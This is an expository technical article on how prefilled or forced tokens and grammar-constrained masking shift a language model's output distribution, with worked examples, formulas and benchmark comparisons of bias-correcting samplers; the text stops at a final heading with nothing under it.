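# How forced or prefilled tokens distort what a language model generates next

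## What does it mean to force tokens on a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text in small pieces called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the network takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoder, the software around the network, then picks one token and adds it to the text. This repeats until it picks a token that marks the end.

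A language model normally generates every token of its reply. Developers, evaluators and attackers often block some tokens, write part of the reply themselves, or tell the model in advance what format the reply must have. Each token depends on the ones before it, so changing one can alter everything that follows.

### How a model generates a reply

The probability of a whole reply is a product of next-token probabilities. For a prompt x and a reply made of tokens y₁ to yₙ:

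p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If a model opens with "No" with probability 0.95 and follows it with a comma with probability 0.6, its reply begins "No," with probability 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. Any distribution over sequences factorises in this way, but language models are convenient because the network computes each factor directly. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of generation methods, explains that drawing tokens one at a time from these factors, which it calls ancestral sampling, is equivalent to drawing the whole reply from p(y | x). Many decoders adjust the probabilities before drawing each token. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and as the temperature approaches zero the decoder always takes the most likely one.

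A chat with a model is also a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's software for running language models, describes how a program turns a list of messages into that sequence. Each message has a role, usually user or assistant, and the chat template adds control tokens to separate the turns. The program then adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The assistant's turn is therefore part of the sequence, and whoever assembles the sequence can put text in it.

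Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. Post-training typically trains only the assistant's outputs (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026, *From Simulation to Enaction*), so the assistant's turn has a special status that it lacks in the base model. Developers also use post-training to teach the model to refuse some requests, usually those whose answers could cause harm.

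### Masking, prefill and format requests

Masking sets the probability of disallowed next tokens to zero and rescales the rest. Many authors call it constrained decoding, or grammar-constrained decoding when a formal grammar defines what is allowed. *Structured outputs*, a manual page from Claude's developer Anthropic, gives a simple example. A developer gives the model an email from John Smith, who wants a product demonstration. The developer asks for the key facts in JSON, a text format that stores data as quoted field names and values inside braces, and supplies a schema with four required fields: name, email address, plan of interest, and whether the sender requested a demonstration. The last field accepts only true or false.

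In the version of this feature that *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes, a component called a completion engine receives the tokens so far at each step and tests every token in the vocabulary as a possible continuation. It returns a list of ones and zeros, called the mask, and the decoder removes every token marked zero before it samples. At the start of the email task, the mask allows almost nothing except an opening brace, but once the model is inside the quotation marks of the name field, it allows nearly any text. Masking guarantees only the form of the output. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), which applies masking to program code, notes that the method does not guarantee that the generated program is correct or that generation ever finishes.

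A prefill is text that someone other than the model places at the start of the model's turn, or inside it, and that the model then continues. In Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older manual page, the developer asks about a favourite colour and starts the answer with words that already choose green and end in "because", so the model only has to supply the reasons. The same page recommends prefilling a single opening brace, which makes the model skip its introductory remarks and go straight to the JSON. Prefilling is simple with open models. Hugging Face's software removes the end-of-turn token from the last assistant message and lets the model continue from there.

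The inserted text doesn't have to come at the start of the visible answer. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they preferred indie or blockbuster video games and inserted text favouring the one the model didn't prefer. Depending on the version, the text was a piece of private reasoning cut off mid-sentence, roughly the first 25 words of the answer, or an entire earlier reply that the model had never given.

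A format request is an instruction in the prompt, such as "answer in JSON", that doesn't block any tokens. The model may comply, or it may start with a friendly sentence that breaks the program reading the output. According to Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, such requests make the model more likely to follow a format but don't guarantee it.

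In practice, these methods overlap. When a developer switches on structured outputs, Anthropic's service masks tokens and adds a system prompt that explains the expected format. Anyone who compares results with the feature on and off is measuring the combined effect of the mask and the added prompt.

### Why developers and evaluators interfere

The most common reason for masking tokens is that another program has to read the output. A missing brace that a person could overlook makes a parser stop with an error. Tool calls also need valid output, because other software reads the function name and arguments from it and runs the function. Masking may also improve the answers. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that, with the prompt, output format and reasoning held fixed, masking the final answer generally improves performance, because probability that would have gone to invalid answers moves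 to valid ones.

Masking was once available mainly to people who ran the model themselves. The method in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) did not work with commercial services such as OpenAI's, which did not expose the probabilities it needed. Companies now sell masking as a built-in feature.

Starting with the Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic's service returns an error if the final message is a partly written assistant reply, known as a prefill. Earlier models still accept prefills, and developers can still insert assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists what developers used prefills for and recommends alternatives. To fix a format or skip a preamble, they can ask for the format they want or use structured outputs. To resume a broken-off reply or refresh the context in a long conversation,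 they can move the text into the user's turn. To avoid unnecessary refusals, they can write a clear prompt. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machine can still prefill its replies.

Evaluators use prefill to study behaviour that rarely appears unprompted. They might place a model midway through bad conduct and check whether it continues. *AuditBench* (2026), a test bed for methods of finding hidden behaviours in models, gives its automated investigator a tool that forces a reply to begin with chosen text.

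### A forced prefix is exact conditioning

All of these methods work because the network's output depends on the tokens in its input, and the input doesn't record who chose them. For the same prompt and tokens, the next-token distribution is therefore the same whether the model sampled those tokens or someone typed them in.

The factorisation shows what follows for a prefill. Call the inserted text u and a possible continuation v. The probability of v given u is:

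p(v | x, u) = p(u, v | x) / p(u | x)

The factors belonging to u appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. This leaves the product of next-token probabilities for v, which is what the model uses when it continues from u. Prefilling u therefore gives an exact sample from the model's distribution over replies that begin with u. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) treats this as the easy case of constrained generation. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) makes the stronger claim that conditioning on a prefix is the only kind of inference that these models make tractable.

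Suppose a model opens its reply to a yes-or-no question with "No" 95% of the time and "Yes" 5% of the time, and that after "Yes" it defends the answer in 80% of cases and retracts it in the other 20%. In 1,000 free replies, about 40 would defend a "Yes" and 10 would retract one. If a developer forced all 1,000 replies to open with "Yes", about 800 would defend it and 200 would retract it.

The model defends "Yes" four times as often as it retracts it, whether or not the developer forces that opening. But forcing makes the opening far more common, so replies that open with "Yes" and defend it rise from 4% of the total to 80%. Someone who read only the forced replies could easily conclude that the model believes the answer is yes. Those replies are evidence only of how the model continues after opening with "Yes", which it does in one reply out of twenty when nothing is forced.

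KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Reddy and colleagues show that when a mask limits which tokens a model can generate at a step, the divergence is the logarithm of one over the probability the model had given to the allowed tokens. This rule covers forced tokens because forcing a token is the same as masking out all the others. The model here had given "Yes" a probability of 0.05, so forcing it moves the first-token distribution by ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Forcing "No" would move it by only 0.05 nats.

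Masking over many steps is generally not exact conditioning. The mask allows any token that some valid ending could follow, however unlikely the model is to produce that ending. Exact conditioning weights each token by its future validity, the probability that the model will finish with a valid output if it continues freely from there. The difference can be large. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) constructs a case with two valid strings in which masking produces one of them 40% of the time and exact conditioning produces it about 6% of the time.

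A forced prefix is equivalent to a sampled one when their tokens are the same, but texts that look identical on screen can consist of different tokens. For example, a tokenizer can encode three opening square brackets in a row as one, two or three tokens. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* identifies this ambiguity as a practical nuisance. For models that reason before they answer, Hugging Face warns that if a developer prefills the visible answer, the software closes the reasoning block before generation starts. The model then continues from an answer with no reasoning before it, a sequence that might hardly ever occur in normal use.

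### Three meanings of "distortion"

Writers often say that a constraint "distorts" a model's output, but they mean at least three different things by it. A format request need not involve any of them. It changes the prompt, which may well change the quality of the answer, but it doesn't remove any tokens from the model's choices or insert any into its reply.

Sampling bias is the gap between the distribution that masking produces and the target distribution, which is the model's own distribution over whole outputs, restricted to the valid ones and rescaled to sum to one. *AdapTrack* (2025), which proposes a way to mask without this bias, expresses the ideal as a ratio, so that if the unconstrained model produces one valid output three times as often as another, the constrained model should too. Prefill meets this standard automatically because of the cancellation described above.

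Exclusion is the loss of an answer that the model would otherwise give. Suppose the email from John Smith had said nothing about a demonstration. The schema would still require true or false, and the model could not output "unclear". Better sampling cannot fix this, because the target distribution also lacks the missing answer. A refusal written in ordinary sentences does not fit the schema either, so Anthropic lets a refusal override the schema, but the developer's program may then be unable to read the output. Prefill excludes answers too, since a reply forced to open with "Yes" cannot open with "No", although the model can still change its answer later.

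The third meaning concerns off-policy text, which is text in the model's turn that came from somewhere else, as opposed to on-policy text, which the model generated itself. *Thought Branches* (2025), a study of models' written reasoning, uses a slightly narrower definition, counting an insertion as off-policy only if the model would not plausibly have written it. Models can behave differently after off-policy text even though the conditioning is exact. One sign of this is higher entropy, which means that the model spreads its probability more widely over the next token. In one 70-billion-parameter chat model, Asvin G. and Lindsey found a median entropy of 0.02 nats on the model's own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text. The higher figure is about the entropy of an even choice among five or six tokens. The web text also lacked a chat template, so the two conditions differed in more than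 authorship.

Forcing a "Yes" that has a 5% probability is a mild case, because the model opens that way by itself in one of every twenty replies. Longer insertions quickly become improbable. If a person writes 25 tokens and the model would have given each of them a probability of one in ten, the chance of the model writing the whole passage by itself is one in 10²⁵. The continuation is still an exact sample from the model's conditional distribution, but we would never see what that distribution looks like through ordinary use.

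## Why does blocking invalid tokens change the odds among valid ones?

Masking keeps the allowed tokens in the proportions the model gave them, even if some of them lead almost entirely to invalid text. Outputs that begin with such tokens then appear far too often. Park, Wang and colleagues named this problem in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024). *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) credits that paper with showing that rescaling the probabilities at every step distorts the model's distribution over valid strings.

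### The masking rule and the target distribution

Write s for the text so far, v for a possible next token and p(v | s) for the model's probability of that token, leaving out the prompt. Masking draws the next token from:

q(v | s) = p(v | s) / Z(s) if the mask allows v, and 0 otherwise

Z(s) is the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at that step.

The target distribution rescales only once, over whole outputs:

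r(y) = p(y) / h₀ if y is valid, and 0 otherwise

Here h₀ is the total probability of all valid outputs, which is the chance that an unconstrained reply would satisfy the constraint. Each valid output's probability is divided by h₀, so the odds between any two of them are unchanged.

Masking uses a different divisor for each output. Reddy and colleagues multiply the masking rule over all the steps of a valid output and get:

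q(y) = p(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Z₁ to Zₙ are the total probabilities the model gives to valid tokens at each step in generating y. A small Z means that the model puts most of its probability on invalid tokens at that step. Masking divides the original probability of y by every Z, so it favours outputs that include steps where Z is small.

### A five-bit example

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through a small case adapted from the 2024 paper. A model writes five bits, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability each time, so each of the 32 possible strings has a probability of 1/32. The grammar accepts 00000 and any string that starts with 1, for a total of 17 valid strings. Since the model gives these strings equal probability, each has a probability of 1/17, or about 6%, in the target distribution.

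Both bits can begin a valid string, so the mask removes nothing at the first step, and half of all outputs start with 0. The only valid string that starts with 0 is 00000, so the mask blocks 1 at each of the four remaining steps. Every output that starts with 0 therefore becomes 00000, which gives that string a probability of 1/2. The formula gives the same answer. Z is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four, so the product is 1/16, and dividing the string's original probability of 1/32 by 1/16 gives 1/2.

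| String | Model alone | Masking | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| Each of the 16 strings starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| Each of the other 15 strings starting with 0 | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

The 15 invalid strings had a combined probability of 15/32. The target distribution spreads this across all 17 valid strings, but masking gives all of it to the one valid string that starts with the same bit as the invalid ones and leaves the probabilities of the other 16 unchanged.

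*AdapTrack* describes the same effect in ordinary programming. A programmer using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a software library, wants to calculate the rank of a matrix. The model's most likely completion, at 57.44% probability, is `torch.matrix_rank`, which no longer exists in that version. The second most likely, at 19.21%, is the correct function, `torch.linalg.matrix_rank`. The model gives only 0.20% to `torch.matrix_power`, which exists but does something else.

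The mask allows the token "matrix" because some valid function names begin with it, and the model chooses it 60.46% of the time. Once the text reads "matrix_", the model puts 99.59% of its probability on "rank", which the mask now blocks, and most of the remaining probability on "power". Masking raises the probability of the wrong function from 0.20% to 57.70%, while that of the correct one stays at about 20%. The whole-output correction would give "matrix" a probability of only 0.55% as the first token. A decoder that always takes the most likely allowed token would also go wrong here, because it would also start with "matrix".

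### The correct next-token rule

Sampling from the target distribution one token at a time requires the probability of v given both the text so far and the fact that the finished output will be valid. Write h(s) for the future validity of the text s, and sv for that text with v added. Bayes' rule gives:

r(v | s) = p(v | s) × h(sv) / h(s)

This is the model's own probability for the token, multiplied by the future validity after it and divided by the future validity before it. Mathematicians call this reweighting a Doob h-transform. It turns a random process into the same process conditioned on a later event.

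Multiplying the rule over a whole valid output gives the target probability, p(y) / h₀. Each h in a numerator cancels with the same h in the next denominator, leaving only the last numerator and the first denominator. The last numerator is 1, the future validity of a finished valid output, and the first denominator is h₀.

In the five-bit example, future validity is 17/32 before the first bit. It falls to 1/16 after a 0, because the model would have to write four more zeros by chance, and rises to 1 after a 1, because every continuation is valid. The correct probability of starting with 0 is (1/2 × 1/16) ÷ (17/32) = 1/17, so the correct probability of starting with 1 is 16/17. Masking leaves both at 1/2. Nie and colleagues describe masking as, in effect, setting future validity to 1 for every allowed token.

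### When masking is exact

Masking gives the correct probabilities at a step if and only if every allowed token leaves the model equally likely to complete a valid output. Alpay and Senturk prove this, as do Nie and colleagues.

Suppose first that h(sv) is the same for all allowed tokens. The correct rule then multiplies every allowed probability by the same number, so the proportions among them are the ones that masking uses. Now suppose instead that the two rules agree. For every allowed token:

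p(v | s) / Z(s) = p(v | s) × h(sv) / h(s)

Dividing both sides by p(v | s), which is never exactly zero in an ordinary language model, gives h(sv) = h(s) / Z(s). The right-hand side doesn't depend on v, so future validity must be the same for every allowed token. The distribution over whole outputs is exact only if this holds at every step that masking can reach.

Even very low future validity causes no bias if it is equally low everywhere. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation with a model that writes three letters, each A, B or C with equal probability. When only AAA and BAA were valid, out of 27 possible strings, future validity was 1/9 after a first letter of A or B, and the masked outputs matched the target. A second constraint banned every string starting with A except AAC. This constraint was much looser, leaving 19 valid strings,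 but future validity was 1/9 after an A and 1 after a B or a C, and the KL divergence rose to 0.38.

A step with only one allowed token can't add bias either. Suppose a format requires an opening brace, but the model would start its reply with one only 1% of the time. Reddy and colleagues measure how far masking moves the model from its unconstrained distribution, and forcing the brace moves it by ln 100, or 4.6 nats. But every valid output starts with the brace, so forcing it doesn't change the odds among them. (It may still affect what the model writes next, for reasons unrelated to sampling bias.) At the first step of the five-bit example, the mask removes nothing, so the measured shift is zero, yet all of the bias arises at that step.

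### How large the bias can be

Alpay and Senturk also prove a limit on the bias at a single step. The KL divergence of the masked distribution from the correct one is at most the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest future validity among the allowed tokens:

KL(q ‖ r) ≤ ln(h_max / h_min)

Dividing the masking rule by the correct rule gives h(s) / Z(s) divided by h(sv), where h(s) / Z(s) is the average future validity of the allowed tokens under masking. This average can't exceed h_max, and h(sv) can't be less than h_min, so the logarithm of the ratio never exceeds the bound.

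For the first bit of the example, masking gives 1/2 and 1/2 where the correct values are 1/17 and 16/17:

KL(q ‖ r) = ½ ln(17/2) + ½ ln(17/32) ≈ 0.75 nats

The bound is ln(1 / (1/16)) = ln 16, or about 2.77 nats. The later steps add no bias, so the bias for the whole output is also 0.75 nats. The bound is loose because it ignores how likely each token is. If the ratio is close to 1, masking must be nearly exact, but a large ratio doesn't prove that the bias is large, because the model may hardly ever choose the token that is less likely to lead to a valid output.

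KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions, and papers use different orders. Reversing the order in the five-bit example gives 0.47 nats. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the reverse order to show that the bias has no upper limit. In its example, a model chooses a certain first token with probability b, and nearly everything it would write after that token is invalid. As the valid share of those continuations shrinks towards zero, the token's probability under the target distribution also approaches zero, but masking still produces it with probability b. The divergence approaches −ln(1 − b), which is 2.3 nats when b is 0.9 and grows without limit as b approaches 1.

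### How errors build up over a long output

The divisors Z₁ to Zₙ multiply, so small differences grow quickly with length. If the unmasked model assigns two valid outputs the same probability, but the mask removes nothing along the first and a tenth of the model's probability at each of 50 steps along the second, masking makes the second output (1/0.9)⁵⁰, or about 194, times as likely as the first.

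Melcer and colleagues describe this growth as exponential and point out that the distortion is worse when the model is confident. Suppose a model writes two letters, choosing A or B with equal probability for the first, and the only forbidden string is AA. After an A, the model would choose B only once in 10,000 times. AB should then make up about one in 10,000 outputs under the target distribution, but masking produces it half the time.

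Reddy and colleagues add up ln(1/Z) over all the steps and average the sum over the masked outputs. They call this the projection tax, and it equals the KL divergence between the masked distribution and the model's unconstrained one. Part of it is unavoidable, because the target distribution is itself ln(1/h₀) away from the unconstrained model. Subtracting that part leaves the sampling bias:

KL(q ‖ r) = average total of ln(1/Z) − ln(1/h₀)

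In the five-bit example, half of the outputs pass through four steps with Z = 1/2, which contribute 2.77 nats in total, and the other half contribute none. The average is 1.39 nats. The constraint itself accounts for ln(32/17), or 0.63, and the remaining 0.75 is bias.

The bias can never exceed the projection tax, which a developer can calculate from probabilities the decoder already has at each step. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) notes that the tax is small when the model already gives most of its probability to valid tokens, so the bias is small too. A large tax is harder to interpret, since it may only mean that the model would rarely have used the format on its own.

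### Which formats show large or small bias

The equality condition helps predict where blocking tokens will distort the odds. A fixed field name in JSON leaves no choice of wording, and a field that accepts only true or false should be nearly safe, because the model will probably finish the object correctly after either value. Free text inside quotation marks can contain almost any token. Closed lists are riskier, especially if the model's most likely answer is not on the list but starts with the same tokens as a listed one, as `matrix_rank` did. Nesting and limits on length or quantity also cause problems, because an early choice can make a valid ending much less likely.

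Nie and colleagues measured the bias in Qwen3-8B, an open model, on five JSON formats. Each format had between 3 and 2,000 valid strings, few enough to compute the target distribution exactly. In a status field with three possible values, masking produced "error" 26.8% of the time, against 8.8% in the target. In a format with four valid strings, masking gave those with type "b" 43.8% of the probability, against 1.7% in the target.

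They reported the overall gap as total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance was 0.44 in the five-bit example and ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 across the five JSON formats. Lowering the temperature didn't remove the gap in a check with a much simpler model. The JSON formats allowed only one spelling of each answer, so the figures may not apply to schemas that accept free text or flexible spacing.

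Nested brackets gave the most extreme result. Nie and colleagues allowed balanced brackets up to 16 characters long and three levels deep, and found a distance of 0.996 from the target with Qwen3-8B. But the model almost never wrote balanced brackets on its own, and nearly all of the target's probability was on the empty string. A developer who asked for brackets would hardly want an empty string, so being far from the target isn't always a fault. With a simple test model, the distance was 0.42. Masking made that model's strings more deeply nested and raised their average length from 2.77 to 5.85 characters.

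Even a simple grammar can produce a large bias. Nie and colleagues found only small gaps between the masked and correct distributions for a pattern of one or more a's followed by one or more b's. But they found a large gap for 30-bit strings with at most 15 ones, using a model that writes a 1 with probability 0.7. Masked strings tend to reach the limit early and then have to end in zeros. The correct probability of starting with a 1 is 0.48, but masking leaves it at 0.7, and the total variation distance between the two distributions over whole strings is 0.91.

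A token limit has much the same effect. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, note that the usual mask doesn't account for how many tokens remain. A model could keep opening braces until it reached the limit, and the output would be invalid even though the mask had allowed every token. In their tests of JSON function calls with a 128-token limit, nearly 5% of outputs broke the format, even when the sampler developed 16 candidates together.

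A related problem affects search systems that find a document by generating its identifier and mask out identifiers that don't exist. Some opening tokens lead to many real documents and others to very few. *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval* (2025) derives a lower bound on the resulting error. The bound is smallest when all documents are equally relevant and grows as relevance concentrates on a few.

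Özgü and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, another open model. The KL divergence between the target and the masked distribution ranged from 0.006 to 0.522 across 14 grammars for expressions that manipulate bits, and from 0.060 to 0.418 across four database queries. They compared the two distributions only on valid outputs that the model had produced without a mask in 1,000 attempts. Such a sample would usually miss an output like `matrix_power`, which the model rarely writes but masking makes common, so these figures probably understate the bias. They also don't measure how many answers became wrong, since the model's most likely valid output may be wrong too.

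### Why nobody simply computes future validity

Computing future validity exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of finding the probability that a text of a certain length will end in the word "love". The sum has to include every text of that length with that ending, and there are about 10⁹⁴ of them with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 positions to fill.

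A cleverer method is unlikely to work in general, because Pachet and Roy prove that the problem is #P-hard even for a constraint as simple as "write exactly this many tokens and then stop". #P is a class of problems that involve counting solutions, and nobody knows a fast general method for the hardest of them. The proof uses a hypothetical model that writes a random string of bits, which serve as true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula. The model stops immediately if these values make the formula true, and otherwise writes one more token before stopping. The probability that it stops early is the fraction of all possible assignments of values that satisfy the formula, so anyone who could compute that probability could also count the solutions.

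In that proof, the constraint is trivial and the difficulty comes from the model. Nie and colleagues prove that the difficulty can also come from the constraint. Even if the model picks symbols at random, computing future validity is #P-hard when the constraint can be any context-free grammar, the type of grammar that describes nested structures such as program code.

These results concern the worst case. If there are only a few thousand valid outputs, a program can score each one with the model and add up the results, as Nie and colleagues did for their JSON formats. Otherwise it has to estimate the total. It could let the model continue freely many times and count the valid endings, but for the bracket strings, Qwen3-8B's future validity at the start was about one in ten million, so most batches of a million attempts would contain no valid string. *GrammarRL* (September 2026) still calls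 exact computation of the target generally impractical, and samplers that correct the bias have to rely on repeated attempts or on estimates that take less computation.

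## Can a constraint be enforced without changing those odds?

The simplest way to preserve the odds is to use no mask at all. In rejection sampling, the model writes a complete output freely. The program keeps the output if it is valid and otherwise throws it away and starts again. An attempt produces a given valid output y with probability p(y) and fails with probability 1 − h₀, so the chance that y is the first valid output is:

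p(y) × [1 + (1 − h₀) + (1 − h₀)² + …] = p(y) / h₀

This is the target distribution, but drawing a valid string from it takes 1/h₀ attempts on average (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025, *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*). In the five-bit example, h₀ is 17/32, so a valid string takes about 1.9 attempts.

Real constraints can take far more attempts to satisfy. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, to write test scripts for the database program SQLite in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025). Only 2 of 500 unconstrained outputs fitted the grammar, which suggests that each valid script would take about 250 attempts.

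### Remembering what failed

Plain rejection sampling can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) proposes CARS, which stores every opening found to be invalid and removes its probability from later attempts.

Suppose the first attempt at the five-bit task is 01011. No valid string starts with 01, so CARS rules out all eight strings that do. Those eight held a quarter of the model's probability, so removing them raises the next attempt's chance of success from 17/32, or 53%, to (17/32) ÷ (24/32), or 71%. All 17 valid strings become more likely by the same factor, so the odds among them stay the same, and CARS is exact from the first output it returns.

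CARS also rules out tokens that the model never tried. At each position in an attempt, it uses the grammar to list every token that would have been invalid there. On one programming task, a single check removed 128,255 of the 128,256 possible first tokens.

An older method, ASAp, comes from the 2024 paper that named the problem. It keeps a similar record, but according to Parys and colleagues it generates each output under the mask and returns it, so its early outputs are biased. On the five-bit task, its first output is 00000 half the time, as with ordinary masking. An output that starts with 1 adds nothing to the record about strings that start with 0, so the next output has the same bias. ASAp has the correct future validity for an opening 0 only after it has generated 00000 once, and from then on it produces 00000 one time in 17.

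Melcer and colleagues describe ASAp differently, as a procedure that discards invalid outputs and tries again without repeating them. That version would be exact but almost as slow as rejection sampling when many errors are possible, because it has to discover each one. Even the version that never discards anything can be slow. Özgü and colleagues report that it took about 84 minutes to produce one database query under a full grammar.

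CARS works poorly when failed attempts have little in common. If a constraint requires a particular word as the twentieth token, each failed attempt rules out continuations of only one 19-token opening, and the model may never write that opening again. In one SQLite test, none of the exact methods produced 100 valid scripts from either of two Qwen models within 2,000 attempts.

### Weighting masked outputs

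Importance sampling keeps the mask and corrects for it afterwards. The program generates several masked outputs, gives each a weight, and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. The right weight is the output's probability under the model divided by its probability under masking. Since masking divides the model's probability by every Z, the weight is the product of those Zs:

w(y) = p(y) / q(y) = Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ

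The decoder has already calculated each Z in order to apply the mask. In the five-bit example, the weights restore the target exactly:

| String | Probability under masking | Weight | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| Each of the 16 strings starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 |

The products add up to 17/32, which is h₀, so the average weight of a batch of masked outputs also estimates how often the model would satisfy the constraint on its own.

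The correction is exact only with an unlimited number of candidates. With ten masked outputs, the program would return 00000 about 7.2% of the time, compared with 50% for masking alone and 5.9% in the target. Some bias remains because a batch may contain too few of the other strings, or none. Loula and colleagues point out that the number of candidates needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the masked distribution, so importance sampling works least well when masking distorts the odds most.

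Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights while the outputs are still being written. It develops several partial outputs, called particles, side by side and repeats three steps:

1. Extend each particle by one masked token.
2. Multiply its weight by the Z for that step.
3. If a few particles hold most of the weight, draw a new set in proportion to the weights, so that promising particles are copied and poor ones disappear.

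*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which no word may have more than five letters. When a sentence about the cost of a home loan reaches "mortg", the model puts nearly all its probability on letters that the mask blocks. Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens, falls close to zero, and the next redraw will probably replace that sentence with one that avoided the word.

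Calculating Z normally means checking every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, which is impractical if each check involves running a program. Lipkin and colleagues instead draw a token from the model, check it, and if it is invalid remove it and draw again. This gives the same distribution as masking, so it saves time without reducing the bias. But the rejected tokens also provide an estimate of Z. The sampler carries on until it has drawn a second valid token, which it uses only for the estimate:

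estimated Z = (1 − probability of tokens rejected before the first valid one) / (1 + total number of rejections)

The estimate is correct on average, which is enough for the weights in sequential Monte Carlo to remain sound.

Better candidates also reduce the number of particles needed. Dang and colleagues first tighten the mask so that it blocks any token after which the output could not finish within the token limit. They then train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler text model, to imitate the language model. For the simpler model, they can calculate exactly how likely the output is to satisfy the constraint, and they use that probability to steer each particle. The weights correct for the differences between the two models. In tests on function calls, database queries and sentences that had to contain given keywords, the method approached the target with far fewer particles than ordinary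 masking did. It works only for constraints that a finite automaton can express, which excludes unlimited nesting.

### Cutting an output and regrowing it

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from one masked output and revises it repeatedly. In the version that Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues propose, each step cuts the current output y at a random position and writes a new ending under the mask, which gives a candidate y′. The candidate replaces y with probability:

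min{1, [p(y′) × g(y | y′)] / [p(y) × g(y′ | y)]}

Here g(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ when the current output is y. Both target probabilities contain the same unknown h₀, which cancels, so the program never has to calculate it. Every intermediate output is valid, and the distribution converges to the target as long as the cut sometimes falls at the beginning.

The simplest variant always cuts at the start, so it generates a whole new output each time. The acceptance rule then reduces to the ratio of the two importance weights. In the five-bit example, a move from 00000 to a string starting with 1 always succeeds, while the reverse move succeeds one time in 16. The probability of 00000 falls from 50% to 27% after one step and to 6.9% after five.

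This restarting variant also did best in the experiments. After ten steps, its measured KL divergence was about a fifth of masking's, while the two variants that could keep part of the old output were still at about half of masking's. Each step requires up to one full generation, and, as Parys and colleagues object, the method gives the user no way to know when to stop.

### Do outputs closer to the target score better?

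Parys and colleagues compared these samplers on Spider, a benchmark of questions about databases. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a query in SQL, the standard database language, for each of 1,034 questions. A query counted as correct if running it gave the right result.

| Method | Correct | Outputs generated per question |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Rejection sampling | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |
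| Markov chain Monte Carlo, 10 steps | 56.9% | 10 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 10 particles | 56.7% | 10 |

Every correction beat masking by at least four points, with a standard deviation of about one point across four trials. Plain retrying recovered essentially all the lost accuracy and took about two outputs per question, because the model already wrote valid SQL about half the time. A developer in that position has little need for a more elaborate method. CARS had about half the KL divergence from the target of the two Monte Carlo methods, but this made no clear difference to accuracy, which varied no more between these methods than between trials.

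Loula and colleagues tested the importance weights separately, using ten candidates per problem. The weights raised accuracy on Spider from 55.9% to 59.7% and the average drug-likeness score of generated molecules from 0.189 to 0.228. On a third task, stating an agent's goal in a formal planning language, accuracy was 8.6% without the weights and 8.3% with them. Adding a simulator that checked whether a known plan would achieve the stated goal raised accuracy to 28.9% without any bias correction. The simulator adds information about the answer, whereas the weights only restore the model's own probabilities. Loula and colleagues conclude that bias from masking may be less severe in tasks like these than in ordinary prose.

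The evidence from molecules is noisier. In the experiments by Parys and colleagues, a chemistry program could read 87% of the molecules from CARS and 70% of those from masking, but the standard deviations were 9 and 16 percentage points. CARS needed 183 attempts to produce 100 new molecules that fitted the grammar, while rejection sampling needed 793.

Fuzzing is the clearest case in which outputs closer to the target distribution were not more useful. A fuzzer searches for bugs by running a program on many altered versions of its starting inputs. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues generated 100 starting inputs with each method and measured what share of SQLite's code branches an hour of fuzzing reached. Inputs from masking reached 28.3%, those from ASAp 29.9%, and those from the best Markov chain variant 33.7%. Yet the ASAp inputs were further from the target than the masked ones. Among the three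 Markov chain variants, the closest to the target had the lowest coverage and the furthest had the highest, although the differences were small. A fuzzer benefits from varied inputs, and the model's own distribution doesn't necessarily provide the most useful variety.

### Predicting future validity with a small model

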